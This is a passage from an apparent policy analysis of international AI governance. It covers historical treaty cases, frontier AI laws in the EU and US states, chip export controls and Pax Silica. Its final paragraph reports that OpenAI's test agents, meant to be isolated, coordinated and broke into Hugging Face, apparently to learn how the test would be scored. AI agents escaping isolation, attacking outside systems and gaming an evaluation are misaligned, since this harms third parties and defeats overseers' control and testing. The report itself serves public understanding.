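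The United Nations press release on the vote shows that the disagreement had little to do with reproductive cloning. Britain, China, India and France opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration, mostly because they thought the text could be read as banning cloning for research too. Norway had banned both kinds at home and still voted no, because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's delegate said that states were still unanimous about reproductive cloning and complained that others had hijacked the initiative.

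The Council of Europe did produce a binding protocol against cloning human beings, which 23 of its 47 members had ratified by 2017. The protocol leaves "human being" undefined, and the Dutch government declared when it signed that it understood the term to mean only a person who has been born. Vague wording helped there because each state could interpret it differently. At the UN, supporters of a complete ban had campaigned openly for years, so other states probably expected them to use vague wording against research.

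UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, tried again starting in 2008. Its working group recommended a convention, called one premature in 2009, and returned to the idea in 2010. Langlois, who observed some of the meetings, reports that the departing chairman of the expert committee thought agreement would never be possible because the dispute was really about the moral status of the embryo. UNESCO dropped the question in 2011. It found more support for a ban in 2015 but had made no practical progress by 2017.

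Cloning resembles recombinant DNA in the table. A ban would have cost almost nothing, and the Council of Europe's protocol offered a model text, but regulated firms did not demand an agreement, no large market exerted pressure, and there was no small group of suppliers. The list therefore predicts the failure correctly but omits its main cause. It should also include whether governments can leave a related dispute out of the agreement without either side treating the omission as a defeat.

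### Other lists of conditions

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four traits: how much risk they pose to safety or security, whether they have military as well as civilian uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there are physical things to control. The last two help explain why a technology may have few suppliers and why others can check compliance. Vermeer uses encryption as a warning. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, but determined users abroad obtained it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American companies lost sales to foreign ones. Officials could monitor a shipment of rocket engines more easily than the spread of an algorithm.

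He also emphasises agreement on norms and attributes the failure of the cloning talks to ethical disagreement. This is right about research cloning, but the states did share a norm against reproductive cloning. Vermeer counts the early recombinant DNA rules as a success because scientists obeyed the moratorium and later work went ahead safely. The table lists them as a failure only because it records whether governments reached an agreement.

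*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements and puts most weight on verification. Its strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and western governments learned its scale only from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards. Yet states had agreed to the convention without any means of checking compliance, so verification seems to matter more for whether states keep an agreement than for whether they make one.

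Inspections can also miss violations. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although inspectors then confirmed the breach. All five of Wasil and colleagues' cases are arrangements that governments made, so they can't show why some attempts at agreement succeed and others fail. Wasil and colleagues add one useful condition, that members receive a benefit such as help with civilian nuclear power. The missile regime similarly offered help with space launchers.

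In *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre examines why some weapons bans last. He finds that bans are more likely to last if few countries need to take part and the rule is simple, such as "no gas" rather than limits on when gas may be used. Some successful bans have had no inspections. A worldwide ban on cloning babies would have been about as simple as "no gas", but countries never agreed to one, so a simple rule isn't enough.

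Agreements that follow a disaster suggest two more conditions: an existing organisation that can bring governments together, and clear evidence of what caused the harm. Chernobyl met both. The COVID-19 pandemic met only the first, because governments disputed the origin of the virus. Members of the World Health Organization needed more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025. After Fukushima, the cause was clear and the IAEA was ready, but governments still rejected a stricter treaty. The cloning talks had the UN and UNESCO, but also produced no binding treaty. An existing organisation can speed up an agreement only if governments already want one.

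### What seven cases can show

Eight true-or-false conditions can combine in 256 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Chance could also produce an apparent pattern. If a coin toss decided every cell, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of the eight rows exactly matched the split between the three successes and the four other results. No row in the actual table does. The pattern about foreign competitors appears only after combining three rows, and combining rows gives many more chances of finding a match. People who fill in such a table also know the results beforehand, so they may settle doubtful cells in whichever way fits those results.

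The selection of cases adds to the problem. The ozone, tanker and missile cases attract attention partly because they ended in agreements, and talks that collapsed early leave fewer records. The cases are not independent either. The United States took part in all seven, and the Reagan administration helped negotiate both the missile regime and the Montreal Protocol in the same few years. Climate negotiators later borrowed the ozone treaties' two-stage design.

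Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found similar doubts in several of them. One author points out that history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and others warn about relying on a single case and a biased record. Hatz still thinks such comparisons are valuable, partly because they can show what is unlikely to work.

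A few cases can rule out simple claims more easily than they can prove a general rule. The missile regime shows that governments can agree before anyone has suffered visible harm. The 1992 tanker amendments show that an agreement can work without the formal consent of the state that proposed it. Recombinant DNA and cloning show that an affordable rule and a ready text do not guarantee a treaty. None of these cases contradicts the claim that success requires some way of dealing with foreign competitors, but one clear exception would refute it.

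## Frontier AI laws and the demand for common rules

Frontier AI laws might lead to an international agreement through their effect on competition, as national rules on CFCs and tankers partly did. The argument has four premises:

1. National laws impose real costs on frontier developers.
2. Those developers therefore want their rivals to face the same rules.
3. The regulating market is so large that foreign developers comply in order to keep selling there.
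4. Governments then seek common rules.

The ozone talks owed more to the regulated firms and the tanker talks owed more to market access, so AI may not need both.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model normally belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the EU's AI Office can add smaller ones. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail.

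The European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

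California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the only one of the three that requires a yearly independent audit.

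| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
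| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | None specific to frontier models | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists a reporting deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours for most incidents in Illinois. Using outside estimates from May 2026, it counts three models above the American computing threshold and about fifteen more above the European one. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used.

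South Korea also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China's rules are mainly about content. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025 it has also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory could build for its own use.

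### The cost of compliance

There is little good evidence on what the frontier duties cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent. But that estimate was for products such as recruitment software, and the Commission made it before the Act had any duties for general-purpose models.

The most prominent American figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, which claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general,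 so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of publishing a safety framework.

Suppose a developer employs 40 people on compliance at $500,000 each and pays $10 million a year for audits and outside tests. The total, $30 million, would be 6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full state duties, but only 0.1 per cent for one that earns $30 billion. A delay would cost far more. If a new model earns $1 billion a month, waiting two months for approval would cost $2 billion. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, although the Commission's power to restrict a model could have a similar effect in Europe.

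Legislators kept the American laws light partly because more burdensome versions failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). Before it passed, legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluators and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The text from the Illinois General Assembly has a similar limit. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would count as a critical safety incident under the relevant heading only if it led to death or injury.

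Critics see this as a serious weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and quotes Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy. If that evidence leads to stricter rules, the present cost will matter less than the rules companies expect next, as with DuPont in 1986.

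The first premise is weak for now, because the large developers can easily afford to meet these duties and many already did much of the work voluntarily.

### What developers asked for in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the Illinois law, including its audits. Anthropic said the law turned safety practices that leading laboratories already followed into a baseline, according to WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

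These positions look like a change from 2025, when industry opposition helped remove outside evaluations from the New York bill and companies complained that the European code's provisions for such evaluations went beyond the Act. Anthropic's explanation suggests one reason for its support. A company that already pays for safety tests loses little if the law requires them, and it gains if a less careful rival has to start paying too. This is a real demand for common rules, though for ones that match what the company already does.

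DuPont asked for international limits in 1986 because it feared more national rules, whereas OpenAI, in its own request, asked for national rules. DuPont also had important rivals in Europe, but OpenAI's closest rivals, such as Anthropic and Google, are American. A federal law would bind most of them without help from foreign governments. It would not bind Chinese developers that stay out of the American market, so companies may still want an international agreement if those developers become stronger competitors.

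A federal law could also spare companies from having to follow differing state rules. Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He worried that states would define AI products differently and that small firms would suffer most. Congress has considered several bills to address the differences among state rules. States also regulated spray cans before the federal ban in the 1970s, but that ban did not quickly lead to a treaty.

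Low compliance costs further weaken the demand for common rules. The chemical company in the earlier example gained 30 from a treaty if it was certain to face national rules. Suppose an AI developer would earn 99 under a treaty and 98 under national rules alone. It would still prefer the treaty if it thought national rules were more likely than not, but it would gain at most 1, which may not justify a long lobbying campaign.

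AI developers also have nothing like DuPont's CFC substitutes to sell, since a safety report does not replace a model that the law has taken off the market. Companies might win customers by being more trustworthy, and firms that audit models would gain new business. Large developers might also benefit if smaller ones could not afford to comply, but the American laws mostly prevent this by giving lighter duties to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

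Developers spoke in favour of international governance before they faced a legal burden. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who had stressed its importance by the summer of 2023, when none of these frontier laws existed. They may have feared the technology, worried about their reputation or wanted to influence future rules. Similar statements now are therefore weak evidence that the laws prompted them.

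### The reach of the European rules

In August 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, researchers on AI governance, published a forecast of the AI Act's influence abroad. They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of the Act outside the EU and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to apply its rules for high-risk systems outside the EU. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and the EU's legislators settled the present duties for general-purpose models only after that. The EU has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so the part of the forecast they were most confident about is still untested.

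The Commission published the first list of signatories to the code of practice in August 2025. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

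Signing the code shows that most leading American developers thought the EU market was worth the trouble. A hypothetical developer with $1.5 billion of European sales would spend $30 million to keep them. But signing does not show that developers changed how they build or test models. Twenty companies had made similar voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the code was ready. Researchers at Oxford later found that companies' own safety frameworks matched much of the code, but some of those frameworks predated the code and had probably influenced it.

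CSIS doubts that American and European rules are similar because of a Brussels effect, in which the EU's market spreads its rules abroad. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which EU negotiators used as a benchmark for their own. Many of the same people and companies also advised on several sets of rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on reducing technical risks for the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. This looks more like how the recombinant DNA guidelines spread, through a small network of scientists.

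EU rules on frontier AI should have effects outside Europe, because a developer usually trains and evaluates one model for the whole world, whereas a tanker owner can run different ships on different routes. If a developer finds a dangerous ability while testing to meet EU rules, it also knows about the danger everywhere else it offers the model. It can still treat Europe differently when it releases the model. In 2024 Meta said it would keep a new version of its Llama model that could handle images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. The dispute was largely about privacy law, but it showed that a large company would sometimes rather lose European users than meet European conditions.

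The duty to report incidents had a poor start. In the summer of 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers at the time of the incident. Its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test, particularly if the companies change their practices worldwide.

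The three American states may affect one another's markets more than the EU does. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common state standard wherever their customers are. That is plausible for companies based in California, which could hardly leave the state's market. But the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect when he wrote, and neither gives a Chinese company with no American customers a reason to comply. A developer that trains a capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations is exempt from the main duties even if it has American customers.

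### Common rules built on national law

The EU has begun to seek an international agreement. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in November 2026 that the EU was raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). She argued that incidents often cross borders and will probably happen again. EU officials also worried that competition was pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

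These reasons fit the fourth premise but not the rest of the argument. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU is mainly trying to protect its people from foreign models, not to relieve its own industry of an unequal burden. In this it is closer to the countries without reactors that wanted a strict nuclear safety treaty. Like them, it would bear little of the burden and needs the agreement of the states that would bear most of it.

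The existing laws could supply the content of a modest agreement. CSIS finds four measures in every framework it compared: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks differ more in the dangers they cover, since the European rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the American laws are limited to catastrophes. An agreement confined to the four shared measures would be easy to accept, but in most of the places that already have such laws, it would restate existing requirements.

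Some researchers have proposed agreements that would demand more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with national law and expects it to become stricter in stages. A company would first have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to obtain approval. Regulators would also audit large data centres and could stop the release of an unsafe model. An international agency would align and monitor the national systems, and a state without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

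Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. This makes the rules easier for a company to accept, but gives it less reason to demand them abroad. He acknowledges that his proposal would make much less sense if frontier models stopped needing enormous amounts of computing power. The proposal also started from American rules that proved easy to remove. In September 2024 Belfield could point to Biden's executive order, which required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it four months later.

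Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether a country's laws and regulator met agreed minimum standards, and the national regulator would oversee its own developers. This should reassure governments that fear losing commercial secrets to foreign inspectors. The plan borrows from ICAO and the IMO, the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping.

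Each state would enforce the rules through its own trade law. Certified states would ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. After a transition period, a state would have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. States are normally tempted to leave enforcement to others, but under this requirement a state that stopped enforcing would lose access to the others' markets. Members could therefore abandon enforcement only by acting together.

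How well the threat of lost exports works depends heavily on who joins first. Suppose a country would save 5 by staying out. It will join if staying out would lose it 8 in AI exports to the certified states, but not if it would lose only 2. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because it could not take effect until most of the large consumers had ratified it. A group of states without the United States would have a harder time, because banning American models would deprive the group's own companies of many of the best ones. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary, but also say the system first needs enough international consensus on minimum standards. In 2023 they hoped governments would agree on its structure within six months of that year's AI summit, but governments did not.

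Britain might have tested a more modest approach. In December 2024, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues described how a planned law could influence developers abroad in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They hoped for a "London Effect", in which companies would follow clear British rules elsewhere and other governments would copy them. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain. The British regulator would normally accept credible assurances from its foreign counterparts, but could act directly in an emergency.

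Such mutual reliance would save developers from repeating the same tests in every country. It would also suit a state with a smaller market than the EU or the United States, much as common data rules suited Sweden. Caputo and colleagues recognised that no country could build such a system alone. Britain has not yet passed the law that was supposed to start it. The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broader AI bill and a single regulator.

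## AI chip export controls as an agreement among suppliers

Britain and the EU have few frontier developers, so the influence of their laws depends mostly on foreign companies wanting to sell to customers there. A state that supplies AI chips has more direct influence, because a developer without enough chips can't train a frontier model, wherever it plans to sell the model. Chips are therefore the part of AI most like missile technology, where seven governments could agree on what to sell.

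### Why chips are a control point

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind. Belfield found that many steps in the supply chain had only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. According to him, the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers also can't rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon outperform old ones.

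### American rules and their followers, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The United States acted alone at first, which put American equipment makers at a disadvantage because Tokyo Electron of Japan could still sell some types of machine that they could not.

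The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed with the United States to tighten their controls, but the three governments published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's next most advanced machines in September.

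The Japanese and Dutch rules in turn influenced American ones. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on equipment. It added machines, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also became more willing to approve some products that faced foreign competition. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024) responds to a later American rule whose title describes it as consistent with controls "implemented by international partners".

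American law also covers some goods made abroad. If a foreign factory uses certain American tools or software to make a controlled chip, the seller may need an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this requirement to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls.

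### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips worldwide but exempted certain allies. Other countries could obtain large numbers of chips if they met safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

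That November, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended another rule for a year. The rule had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would decide licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The missile regime makes the same distinction between its Category I and Category II items. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to American customers.

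Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, including some in Southeast Asia (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)). BIS addressed this with a rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's usual term for AI.)

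An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones.

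Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ calculations at which the American state laws begin to apply. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a service or train a small model, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model.

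The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other American officials.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign that day (KBS World's *Pax Silica*). The Emirates joined in January 2026, and the European Commission announced in June that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according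 to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policies, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure supply chain hubs, and AI security (State Department release, reprinted with the declaration's full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026)). At the meeting, governments discussed what these groups could deliver in six months (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)).

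The declaration does not require anyone to refuse a sale. It defines sensitive technologies by the harm they could do if hostile actors acquired them and gives no technical thresholds, so a licensing officer could not use the definition to decide whether a particular chip needs a licence. It also sets no safety standards for AI models. Governments had addressed that subject five days earlier in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

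Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, were not among the ten signatories. The Netherlands was one of several European countries due to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

Signing the declaration did not protect America's partners from new controls. Singapore joined the day before BIS filed a rule that named Singapore as a diversion risk. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule restricted chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and was likely to disrupt Israeli chip designers that BIS had not already approved.

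### Comparison with the missile regime

| Element | Missile regime, 1987 | AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Seven members, with the Soviet Union and China outside | Companies in five places, with China building its own industry |
| Shared aim | Slow the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons | Limit China's access to advanced chips, with disagreement over how far |
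| List of items | One common list | National lists that partly match |
| Refusals | Members tell one another and consult before undercutting a refusal | No published duty to do either |
| Legal form | Political arrangement carried out through national law | National law, plus political declarations that contain no export rules |

The chip suppliers are more concentrated than the missile suppliers were, yet they have agreed on less. One reason is that American law now often lets the United States control foreign chip sales directly, because advanced chip factories use American tools and software. The United States therefore has less need to bargain with its partners than it did in the 1980s, when it needed Italy's help to stop an Italian company from exporting its own missile technology. No published agreement obliges the United States to consult its partners before relaxing its chip controls.

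The other suppliers have reason to resent this arrangement. If the Dutch government refuses to let ASML sell a machine to a Chinese chipmaker, Nvidia can still sell finished chips to that chipmaker's customers. ASML loses the order, an American company earns the money, and China still gets computing power. The missile regime's "no undercut" policy was meant to prevent this kind of loss.

In late 2026 Congress was moving to use the MATCH Act to further restrict ASML's sales to China, along with its servicing of machines already there. The Netherlands and France strongly opposed the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Like the more distant supplier in the missile example, the Dutch government may see less harm than Congress does in selling older machines, and the bill relies more on pressure than on persuasion.

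### Objections to the controls

The controls are partly meant to secure commercial and military advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). A Chinese state newspaper accused the ten signatories of forming an exclusive circle and blockading the supply chain (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)).

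A defender of the chip controls can reply that the missile regime's members kept their own missiles, and that their controls still slowed some dangerous programmes. But the motive for the chip controls affects what they can achieve later. If their purpose is to keep the United States ahead, China can't get them lifted by making its AI safer. The main conditions for selling H200s fit that purpose, because they protect supplies to American customers and screen out military users but set no requirements for how the buyer tests its models.

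Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), so it evidently took the chips seriously. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, though that judgement is now two years old. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so lifting the controls would probably not end the effort, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder. China could still weaken the controls without matching the best American chips, by selling adequate ones to countries that the United States refuses to supply, as it once supplied Pakistan with missile technology.

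Advanced chips have far more civilian uses than rocket engines do. Belfield proposes controlling very few of them, since he estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The November rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). But AI chips that run a hospital's software can later help train a dangerous model. Apart from that exemption, the rule depends mostly on who the customer is and little on what the customer computes.

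A finished model can also spread without chips crossing a border. Anyone can download published weights, and thieves can copy unpublished ones. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. The Diffusion Rule included export controls on some model weights, but BIS never enforced them and removed them in November. Chip controls can still limit how many people train frontier models and how widely a stolen model can be run.

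### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan for an international AI agency relies on a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that met the agency's safeguards. He takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

The agreement would develop in four stages. First, suppliers would give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, auditors would check data centres at random, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Third, new chips would include security features, such as a way to confirm their location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no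 signal travels faster than light, an answer within two milliseconds would prove that the chip was less than 300 kilometres away. Fourth, members would stop supplying states that did not accept the safeguards.

Belfield expects states with their own AI laws to join because they would not want a "compute haven", a country where developers could escape those laws. He expects importers to join to keep their supply of chips. He acknowledges that some would resent the agreement as unfair, as they resent the NPT. He thinks the agency would probably start without China, but his plan would give China a way to regain access, which the export controls did not offer when he wrote.

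The incentive to accept safeguards works only if suppliers don't offer chips on other terms. An importing state that values the chips more than it minds the safeguards will accept them if it can't get the chips any other way. But if the United States will also sell the chips in return for an investment that the state minds less than the safeguards, it will choose the investment. The American sales to China after trade talks, and the repeated changes to the rules since 2025, suggest that the US government would find it hard to give up this kind of bargaining.

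### Limits on buyers and limits on development

The Secure Chips Agreement would limit AI development because its members would also have to follow the safeguards. The United States would therefore need national rules for its own developers, but it has only state laws and voluntary promises. The Diffusion Rule, which came closest to linking chips with safety, was a condition that Washington set for other countries, and the next administration abandoned it within four months.

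For now, the supplier controls limit who may buy or rent advanced chips. They probably slow some Chinese developers, but no government has agreed to limit what its own companies may train. American developers could use a larger lead to be more careful or to build more powerful models sooner.

The November rule may make a later agreement easier to check. Exporters are now expected to keep records of how foreign data centres screen their customers, and enforcing any limit on large training runs would require similar information. But these records concern Chinese access to computing power abroad, so they would not reveal a dangerous training run by an American company in the United States.

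## AI incidents, draft texts and the consent of the leading states

Chip controls restrict who can buy computing power, but an agreement on AI safety would also have to restrict the companies that already have it. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so the agreement would need the consent of both governments. Visible harm abroad and a draft text that was already available also helped some of the earlier agreements. By December 2026 there had been some alarming AI incidents and several international statements, but neither the United States nor China had signed the two statements that dealt directly with frontier models.

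### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out.

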